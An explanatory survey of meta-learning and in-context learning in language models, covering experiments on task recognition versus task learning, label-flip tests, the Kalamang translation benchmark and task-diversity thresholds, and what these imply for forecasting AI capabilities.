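# Meta-learning in large models and the difficulty of forecasting their capabilities

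## How a trained model can learn without changing its weights

Meta-learning is training on many tasks that produces a system able to learn new ones. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly with small networks and artificial problems. It drew much wider interest in 2020, when a large language model turned out to get better at many tasks after reading a few examples. Improving at a task by using information in the input, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

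A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the model's errors on a body of data. The context window is the amount of text or other input the model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with one another or over time. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory.

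A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so correcting a chatbot in the middle of a conversation does not change them. If its later answers improve because of the correction, the improvement must come from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes anew from the contents of the context window. The improvement is lost when the window is cleared, unless the harness has saved a note and includes it in later input.

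### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-learning runs on two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop is slow: it goes through a great many tasks during training and changes the weights. The inner loop is fast, runs in the activations on a single task, and leaves the weights alone. The outer loop's product is a learning procedure, the computation by which the model turns examples or feedback into better performance. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the training as four steps, repeated many times over:

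1. Reset the model's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task at random.
3. Generate one or more sequences of data from that task.
4. Adjust the weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the prediction error on those sequences.

Because of the reset in step 1, the model carries nothing from one task to the next except the small change to its weights. The next task is usually a different one, so over many rounds the changes that last are mostly the ones that help across tasks.

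The quantity that training minimises makes this precise. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p(D)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\; y_j\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and D for the examples of one task, drawn from a distribution of tasks p(D). The model f receives the first j − 1 examples with their answers, then the next question x_j, and predicts its answer. The loss ℓ measures how far that prediction is from the right answer y_j. The formula adds up the losses after zero examples, one, two and so on, then averages this sum over tasks.

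Minimising this sum rewards learning because the weights are the same for every task while the right answers differ. The model can identify the current task only from the examples it has already seen, so any computation that does this lowers all the later terms. A model that identifies the task after two examples also has a smaller sum than one that needs ten. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. An agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, whereas an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns how to explore a new one.

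Genewein and colleagues show that a Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible average loss. It treats every task in the training distribution as a candidate, weights each by its prior probability and its fit to the data so far, and averages their predictions using those weights. A flexible enough model trained to convergence makes nearly the same predictions, though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. Large commercial models may fall short of this ideal because of limited data, imperfect optimisation or inputs unlike anything in training. Genewein and colleagues present it as a principle for reasoning about such models, not a full description of them.

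### An invented operation

Suppose a model reads 3 # 1 = 7, then 2 # 5 = 9, then 4 # 2 = 10, and then has to complete 5 # 3. The rule is a # b = 2a + b, so the answer is 13. A model that can only recall has no stored fact about this use of the symbol. It might fall back on something common in its training data, such as ordinary addition, and output 8 with or without the three examples. A model that learns in context works out the rule from the examples and outputs 13.

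Suppose the training tasks were all the rules of the form a # b = pa + qb, with p and q whole numbers from 1 to 5. There are 25 such rules, all equally likely. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is zero when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. The table compares the best predictor that ignores the earlier lines with the best one that uses them.

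| Question | Answer | Loss, ignoring earlier lines | Loss, using earlier lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 # 1 | 7 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 # 5 | 9 | 3.22 | 0.69 |
| 4 # 2 | 10 | 2.53 | 0 |
| 5 # 3 | 13 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Total | | 11.49 | 3.22 |

The two predictors do equally well on the first line because there are no examples to learn from yet. After the answer 7, only two of the 25 rules remain possible (p = 2, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 4). The answer 9 eliminates one of those, and the predictor that uses the context makes no errors from then on. Training that reduces the total error therefore pushes a model towards the results in the right-hand column. Kirsch and colleagues use this pattern to define a learning algorithm. A function from examples and a question to a prediction qualifies if its predictions improve as the number of examples grows.

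Picking one rule out of 25 already covered in training is closer to task recognition (using examples to identify a task the model already knows how to do) than to task learning (acquiring a rule or method the model did not have before). The examples alone never determine the rule, because infinitely many stranger formulas also fit the three lines. Similarly, in an example from Ortega and colleagues, a fourth-degree polynomial continues the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 29. A learner needs a prior bias towards certain rules, and in meta-learning that bias comes from the training tasks.

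Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment close to this toy case (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025). They trained a small network to complete equations in finite groups, which are sets of elements with a multiplication-like operation that obeys a few fixed laws. They wrote the equations in 16 symbols and reassigned the symbols at random in every sequence, so the weights could not store what any symbol meant. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of equations in the context. It stayed near perfect on eight-element groups left out of training, including on questions where the model could not copy an answer from earlier in the sequence. Accuracy collapsed on magmas, structures whose operation need not obey any law, but this is weak evidence against the model because, without laws, the equations already shown may not determine the next one. A stronger sign of weakness is its accuracy of only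 about 60% on questions that required chaining equations together by the associative law.

### From recurrent networks to GPT-3

Two groups showed in 2016 that the inner loop could be a complete trial-and-error learner. Both trained recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a network from rewards instead of correct answers. An earlier line of work, started by Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001, had done something similar with correct answers. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the network its own past actions and rewards as input, kept the hidden state while the network faced the same problem, and reset it when a new problem began. A recent survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes the method as slow learning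 in the weights and implicit fast adaptation in the hidden state.

The simplest test Duan and colleagues ran was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, where a player has to split a limited number of pulls between trying machines out and using the best one found so far. With five machines and ten pulls, their network earned 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method with optimality guarantees, and 5.0 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When they then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins player, it matched the Gittins score, so the network was able to carry out the better procedure, but the outer loop had failed to produce it.

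Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, froze the network's weights during testing, so any learning had to happen in its activations. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance on bandit problems dropped to chance. In a version with eleven machines, one gave a low reward but revealed which of the others held the jackpot. The trained network chose that machine first, giving up a little reward, and then stayed on the jackpot. Another test adapted Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. Each episode used a new pair of unfamiliar images, one of which always carried the reward. The network guessed on the first trial and chose the rewarded image from the second trial on, even with images it had not seen in training. However, even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached top performance on this test.

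The bandit tests of Wang and colleagues also showed that a learned procedure is fitted to the tasks that produced it. Networks trained on machines with linked payouts (if one is good, the other is bad) exploited the link and did very well on such machines, but they did worse than other networks on machines with independent payouts.

In all this work the researchers built the set of tasks on purpose. By contrast, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Learning from examples was not an explicit target. In their account, it appeared anyway because text often repeats a small task within a single passage, and a model that picks up the pattern from the beginning predicts the end better. Genewein and colleagues therefore call such models implicitly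 meta-trained. Brown and colleagues had, however, thought it plausible that in-context learning would grow with model size, and they built GPT-3 to test that.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by putting a random punctuation mark or space between all the letters of a word and asking for the original. The model got 8.26% right with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example, and 67.2% with 100 examples. The training text is unlikely to have contained the task because the format is so artificial, though Brown and colleagues could not confirm this. When the task was spelling words backwards, accuracy stayed below half a percent however many examples the model saw. On most of the benchmarks, examples improved performance more in larger models. The GPT-3 figures are for a 2020 model whose context window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

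Later language models can do something similar to the # operation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models sums that were all off by one (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5) and then asked for 3 + 3, which is 7 under the pattern. All six picked up the pattern, more reliably with more examples, and the best two were nearly perfect after eight. Ye and colleagues then examined the internals of one of the models, Gemma-2, which has 9 billion weights. They think that its early layers compute the ordinary sum, that certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) detect the mismatch at each example's printed answer, and that later heads carry the "+1" over to the new question. Gemma-2 scored 86% with 16 examples. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of the later heads with the outputs those heads give on normal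 sums, the score fell to zero and the model did ordinary addition without a mistake. Doing the same to six random heads changed very little.

### Instructions, feedback and exploration

Models can learn in context from more than worked examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning as any case in which earlier parts of a sequence help with later predictions or decisions, provided the model acquired that use of context by training across many sequences. The test is whether the best possible policy with access to the history outperforms the best possible policy that sees only the present input and the time step. An instruction such as "translate English to French" therefore counts, as does a list of translated pairs, because both indicate which task the model faces. Explanations attached to worked answers also count,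 and they can improve results beyond what instructions achieve. So do the reward signals in the 2016 experiments, and exploration, in which an agent runs its own experiments to find out what causes what and uses the findings later. Language models can even become better at learning within a single context, where they learn later tasks in a related series faster than earlier ones.

Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with the objection that using "learning" this broadly makes the word meaningless, since it would also cover making a verb agree with its subject. They reply that a model which reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions has clearly learned something, and that simpler cases differ from this one in degree. The interesting cases are those where the model generalises, meaning it can pick up something new in whatever form it comes and apply it beyond the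 setting where it appeared. Training does not guarantee this ability. A model that can get by on memorised answers or a shortcut in the data may never develop the general procedure.

This kind of learning matters for capability forecasts, which are dated, checkable statements about what AI systems will be able to do, with a probability or a range. A benchmark score records what a system did with the context and harness it had at the time. If part of the system's ability lies in a learning procedure, the same weights may do considerably more with a manual, a run of feedback or a better harness, so a forecast that starts from today's scores may miss what the system can learn to do. It may also miss less than one would think, because the systems behind past trends were already learning in context, and extending those trends captures some of the effect without modelling it. It is unclear how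 much of the effect this leaves out, and whether the omission causes errors in forecasts of overall progress or mainly in forecasts of which particular abilities will appear and when.

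## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

How far a manual or a set of examples can raise a model's scores depends partly on whether the model can learn anything new from them. If they only indicate which existing abilities to use, the model's training sets the limit, and a forecaster could in principle map it in advance. If the model can also learn new methods from them, the limit is much harder to find.

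### A test for each ability

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the distinction between task recognition (identifying a known task) and task learning (acquiring a new rule or method) into a condition that an experimenter can check. Take a prompt with K examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, followed by a new input x_test. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

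$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{K}\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{K}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}\big)$$

On the left the model has the input-label pairs, while on the right it has the same inputs and labels with no record of which belongs to which. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the inputs doesn't change the model's prediction. A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, regardless of which word is paired with which review, but a model that has to learn a new mapping needs the correct pairs.

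Researchers can therefore tell the two abilities apart by changing the labels. The table gives the expected accuracy on film reviews, half of which are positive. Every row is scored against the true sentiment, and in the last row "foo" stands for negative and "bar" for positive.

| Labels in the examples | Model that ignores the pairing | Model that follows the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
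| Random | High | About 50% |
| Flipped ("positive" and "negative" swapped) | High | Far below 50% |
| Arbitrary ("foo" and "bar") | About 50% | High |

A model must follow the pairing to learn a task from examples, but it can also follow the pairing when it already knows the rule. The ideal predictor for the # operation needed the pairs to identify which of 25 rules applied, and its training had covered all 25. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own results, a model that seems to learn a mapping may be matching the examples to something from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. To establish task learning, an experimenter has to show both that the model's predictions follow the pairs and that it did not already have the rule.

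### Examples as evidence

The best-developed theory of recognition is Bayesian. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, began from the fact that a document usually sticks to one hidden pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that infers the concept from the opening lines predicts the rest better, so training rewards this inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish". In their notation,

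$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

This is the same kind of weighted average that Genewein and colleagues described, taken over concepts. With a finite list of tasks t, prior probabilities π(t) and N independent examples, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$p(t \mid \text{examples}) = \frac{\pi(t)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i, y_i \mid t)}{\sum_{s} \pi(s)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i, y_i \mid s)}$$

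Suppose there are two rules, A with a prior of 99% and B with a prior of 1%, and each example is ten times as probable under B as under A. The probability of B rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. A few examples can thus bring out an ability that the model almost never shows unprompted. If B has a prior of zero, however, its probability stays at zero after any number of examples, because each update multiplies it by the likelihood of the new example. The probability shifts to the available rules that fit best, and the model will look right wherever their answers agree with B's.

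The number of examples matters less than how well they distinguish between possible rules. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", whereas Australia → Sydney rules out "capital". They asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model, to name a country's sport using the rule shown by the examples. It got 20% right after eight ambiguous examples and 60% after eight that pointed to a single rule.

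Xie and colleagues proved that their predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. The proof assumes that the concept was among those in training. To test what happens when it was not, they trained a small transformer (the design behind current language models) on artificial documents generated from five concepts, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The model became more accurate when prompts contained more and longer examples of those concepts, but in-context learning failed on five new concepts.

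The same experiment gives reason to doubt that this ability can be inferred from a model's training loss. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, ended with nearly the same error on held-out documents (1.33 and 1.35), but given 64 examples, the transformer got 81% right and the LSTM 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may have done better because it resembles the process that generated the data.

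How far the zero-prior argument applies to real models depends on which tasks are on the list. If the list holds exactly the tasks in the training data, the model cannot learn a new one. But training on many straight lines might produce a model whose list includes every straight line, even those absent from the training data. Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with familiar operations such as copying or reordering.

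The prior can also change within a single prompt. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a series of number-prediction problems, each based on a different straight line. The model at first predicted rising lines, but the true lines all fell steeply. After two problems, it predicted falling lines before it was given any data from the next problem. The model's initial prior is therefore less of an obstacle than a fixed prior would be. This is not evidence that a rule with zero prior probability can become more probable, since GPT-3's training data surely included falling lines.

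### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. They used two ways of scoring answers, 16 examples per prompt and 26 datasets (six for the two largest models). Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models. Other changes often lowered it more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.

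The models evidently got the type of text and the type of answer from the examples, and the connection between the two from their training. Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, such models do not learn new tasks at test time.

One of the six models, MetaICL, was trained further on a large collection of tasks, with in-context learning as the explicit objective. It is the nearest thing in the study to deliberate meta-learning, yet random labels lowered its performance by less than one point. Min and colleagues suspect that the extra training taught it to exploit easy cues, such as the format, and to ignore the pairing of inputs with labels. This is plausible because, when the label "positive" already gives away the task, recognising the task is an easy way to lower the training loss, and little pushes the model to learn anything harder.

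Random labels are a lenient test, though, because they have no consistent pattern and even an ideal learner with strong prior knowledge of sentiment would treat them as noise. Flipped labels are a harder test because they consistently contradict that knowledge. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave several model families 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing every answer would have brought it down to 9.7%, so it reversed most of them.

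Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which lowered accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance, while the version with 540 billion did far better. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning arbitrary labels, improving results by 9.6 points in the smallest PaLM. But it also made them worse at giving up the labels' usual meanings. When the labels were flipped, the tuned models never fell below chance, whereas the untuned ones went as low as 31%.

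*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) has similar results for the LLaMA and Falcon families. These models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as the context allowed, so adding examples had not removed the influence of the prior.

Pan and colleagues compared the conditions on 16 datasets and three model families, with sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, which allow only recognition, accuracy was roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, beat chance by about ten points. With arbitrary labels, small models did not improve with more examples, but larger models improved steeply, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their normal accuracy after 16. Accuracy rose more slowly on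 harder tasks.

So the Min result was accurate for most of the models and prompts of its time but generalised poorly to larger models. Recognition came early and then stopped improving, while the ability to follow new pairings grew with scale. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

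These experiments are weaker evidence of task learning than they may seem. A large model can already classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, so the label "foo" only gives an existing category a new name. With flipped labels, the model makes a familiar classification and then swaps the answer. The models clearly use the pairs, but they learn little from them.

### Invented problems and invented meanings

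*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) on nine tasks in which the meanings of words could not help, such as deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is another reversed, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter took the definition of learning from computational learning theory, where a learner has learned a task if its error probably stays below a set bound, even on data distributed differently from the examples. In-context learning can formally meet this definition, which leaves open how well it does so in practice.

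Accuracy varied widely between tasks. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, which capped accuracy at 95%. With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% at counting zeros, 61% at checking reversals and 16% at adding up a vending-machine balance. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. When random words replaced the instructions, accuracy started very low but nearly matched the level reached with real instructions as examples were added, so the examples must have accounted for much of the accuracy. Accuracy fell when the test problems differed in distribution from the examples, most of all with prompts that asked for intermediate steps.

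De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning of a weak kind. Results on closely related problems differed by as much as 31 points, which supports this conclusion. The brittleness is less serious than it sounds, because the conventional classifiers in the study also got worse on shifted data in every task except counting zeros. These classifiers also had 2,000 training examples, so the 72% that a nearest-neighbour method reached on reversals is not directly comparable with the models' 61%. The study left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, but De Wynter expected them to do better while remaining brittle.

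A model may also encode something new and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed common words at random on a hidden grid and gave models a long list of words, made by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one. The words were not related in this way in ordinary text. As the list grew, the models' activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until distances between activations resembled distances on the grid. In this sense the models had encoded a new meaning for each word.

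Lepori and colleagues then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", expressed only as pairs of words. Four open-weights models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, did badly, scoring about 40% at best on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% on the same rules when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models continued the list well when their answer followed it directly, but they struggled when the list was simply put in a user's message and the answer in a separate reply, although their activations reflected the grid just as well.

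Four reasoning models from 2025 (two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were close to perfect when they had the coordinates. Newer models may well have improved, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with undisclosed rules, is a more current test of a related ability. The finding still complicates the definition of task learning, because acquiring a rule seems to have two stages. An experimenter who examined only the activations would credit these models with more learning than one who examined only their answers.

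### A language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, and almost no Kalamang text is online. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language models translate new sentences between Kalamang and English when given passages from a linguist's grammar, entries from a word list and some translated sentences. It scores each translation from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures the overlap in short runs of characters between the translation and a reference. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

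This looks much more like task learning than labelling a bad review "foo" does. The weights could have held very little Kalamang vocabulary, so most of it had to come from the prompt. A model also seemed able to read an explanation of a language's grammar and apply it.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) challenged that last step. A grammar book contains many translated example sentences as well as explanations, and they tested the two separately. Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences. A conventional translation model trained on the sentence pairs did about as well as the language model with the book. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

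Even given their reply, the Kalamang result involves more than recognition, because a model that picks up words and patterns from sentence pairs and applies them to a new sentence has learned something new. The model could already translate well, though, and the pairs gave it material for that skill. The reply does undermine the idea that the model learned from the grammar's explanations. Anyone forecasting what a model could do with a manual would therefore have to ask whether the manual contains worked examples.

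### Unfamiliar tasks built from familiar parts

Kalamang will not stay unfamiliar to models, because the grammar book is free online and any model trained after the benchmark came out may have had both the book and the benchmark in its training data. Outsiders usually cannot check, since the leading companies do not publish their training data. An unfamiliar task is one whose rule or structure the training data do not cover, as far as anyone can tell.

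Failure without examples does not show that a task is new to a model, because the model may fail simply because nothing in the prompt indicates which task it faces. Recognition and learning can both produce a low score without examples and a high score with them. Random symbols, like those Todd and colleagues used for their algebra problems, prevent a model from recalling stored answers, but they do not make the structure of a task new. Counting zeros in a string, for example, is a textbook exercise whichever symbols are used. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by generating all the training data themselves, but their models were far smaller than any in commercial use. Tong and colleagues faced the problem when they used × to mean addition in prompts for Qwen3-235B. They could not confirm that the training data never used the symbol that way, so they claimed only to be testing a mismatch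 between symbol and task.

Familiar and unfamiliar are in any case not the only options. A task may be new as a whole and consist entirely of parts that the model knows. Tong and colleagues accept the zero-prior argument: a Bayesian predictor cannot select a task that has no prior probability. They then consider a task that breaks down into K steps, each covered by training. The model handles one step at a time, so it never has to recognise the whole. With N worked demonstrations, each showing every intermediate result, they bound the error by

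$$\big|M(y \mid z_N) - p(y \mid x, t^{\dagger})\big| \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k(N)\Big]$$

Here M is the probability that the actual model assigns to an answer y after the prompt z_N, and p is the probability that the new task t† assigns to y for the input x. α_k measures how quickly the demonstrations single out the right task at step k, β_k combines difficulties that do not depend on N, and ε_k is the gap between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian predictor. More demonstrations shrink the exponential part but do not necessarily shrink ε_k. With ten steps and a gap of 0.01 at each, the bound never drops below 0.1. A single badly learned step can also account for most of the sum.

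Tong and colleagues illustrated this with a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. They trained it on six-digit additions and then tested it on seven-digit ones. One plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplication by ten. Another required seven-digit additions along the way, and with that plan the model did worse than when it answered directly. The experiment is small, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a standard way of adding up errors. But together, the experiment and the bound explain how a system could do a task its training never covered without contradicting the Bayesian account.

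In both the theory and the experiment, the model received the plan, so it only had to recognise each step and carry it out. A model that finds the plan itself, from examples or from its own failed attempts, gains a method it did not have before. This is task learning by the definition above, even though every part was familiar. Fifty known operations can form more than 300 million different five-step sequences, so even from a complete list of the tasks in a model's training data, we could not tell which of these sequences it could find.

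## When general learning procedures appear during training

Researchers can generate the training data for small models themselves. This lets them increase the number of tasks step by step, see when a model stops relying on a list of known tasks and starts to handle the whole family those tasks came from, and look for signs that precede the change. Most of these experiments use transformers with 2 to 12 layers and artificial tasks, such as fitting lines to random points.

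### From memorising to learning

Kirsch and colleagues needed thousands of tasks and had only a few image datasets, so they made new tasks out of old ones. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten labels. For each task they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the labels, then applied both to every image x_i and label y_i:

$$D^{(k)} = \{(A^{(k)}x_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(y_i))\}$$

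Each number in the new input is a random mixture of all the pixels in the original image. A person could no longer read the digits, but images that looked alike still give similar inputs. The scrambled threes might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in another.

For an ordinary network that saw one image at a time and had no examples to learn from, the number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it was storing them. A transformer that read a sequence of labelled images could fit more tasks, and beyond a certain model size and number of tasks, there seemed to be no limit to how many it could fit. At that point it also did well on scramblings that were not in its training data.

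Kirsch and colleagues compared accuracy at the beginning and end of each sequence. With few training tasks, the transformer was accurate on them from the first image and did not improve, so it had memorised them. With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on training tasks, which is task recognition. With at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks, it also improved on new scramblings, including scramblings of a different dataset.

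Kirsch and colleagues trained each learner in the first two columns of the table on scrambled MNIST, then gave it 99 labelled examples of a new task and had it predict the label of the 100th. The conventional network had no such training and learned each new task by gradient descent, adjusting its weights after every example. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Images in the new task | Transformer | LSTM | Conventional network |
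|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

After training only on digits, the transformer learned to classify clothing and Japanese characters from 99 examples better than gradient descent did. It learned very little from photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues gave it features from a network already trained on photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%, so the raw pixels caused much of the difficulty. The procedure is general only within limits, since every task had the same input size and the same ten labels. An earlier method with more built-in structure also beat it on all five datasets.

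The LSTM's poor scores led Kirsch and colleagues to look at memory. An LSTM must hold everything it learns from a sequence in a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer stores numbers for every position in every layer. Kirsch and colleagues varied the size of this memory in several architectures and found that those with equal memory learned about equally well, even when one had far more weights than another. The LSTM that beat a transformer in the experiment by Xie and colleagues only had to identify one of five concepts, which probably takes much less memory.

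The general procedure appeared only after about 35,000 training steps in which the loss hardly moved, and the loss then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the model memorised small biases in the training data and got worse at unseen tasks. Anyone testing it on new tasks then would have concluded that it was moving away from general learning.

The length of the plateau depends on how the model is trained. Larger batches, in which the model sees more tasks before each change to its weights, shortened it, while more training tasks overall lengthened it. A small change to the optimiser more than halved it. When Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed order of labels for part of each batch, the plateau vanished, and the model went smoothly from memorising to learning. They suspect that language also contains many easy sub-tasks like this, in which case a large language model might never show such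 a plateau. They stopped training at 50,000 steps, when some runs had memorised, some had generalised and some were still on the plateau. The number of tasks found to produce general learning therefore depends partly on how long the models were trained.

### How many tasks, and how different

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared a transformer directly with the best possible predictor of each kind. In their experiment, a task is a set of eight weights w. Each example consists of eight random numbers x and an answer y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus some noise, and the model gets up to 16 examples. Training used a fixed list of M tasks. The best predictor for this list averages the M sets of weights according to how well each fits the examples so far:

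$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_{j} \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and E_i is the total squared error of the i-th task on the examples. The best predictor for all possible weights is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

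The rows of X are the inputs, y is now the vector of all their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits weights directly to the examples and shrinks them slightly towards zero. The training tasks do not appear in the formula, so a model that computes it can handle any w.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the model on more sequences from the same tasks to see which of the two it would move towards. The extra data made it more like the list predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when the number was above it, even though the list predictor would have achieved a lower training loss.

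Above the threshold number of training tasks, the transformer did well on new tasks because it had not fully minimised its training loss. This is an exception to the principle, set out by Genewein and colleagues, that a well-trained model approaches the Bayesian predictor for its training tasks. Below the threshold, training on more data without adding tasks made the model worse at tasks it had not seen.

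The threshold varied even within this one problem. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights in a task doubled, from about 2^14 at 8 weights to 2^16 at 32. That increase is modest compared with the growth in the space of possible tasks, which is exponential in the number of weights. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12, about an eighth of the larger model's. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large model weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy.

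The number of training tasks does not measure how much they differ from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore controlled how widely the tasks varied. They treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space, or a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and tested the model on tasks near the opposite pole. When the cap reached less than about 120° from its pole, the model did well only inside the cap. With wider caps, it did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise moved the transition to about 135°, while changing the number of dimensions or layers did not visibly move it.

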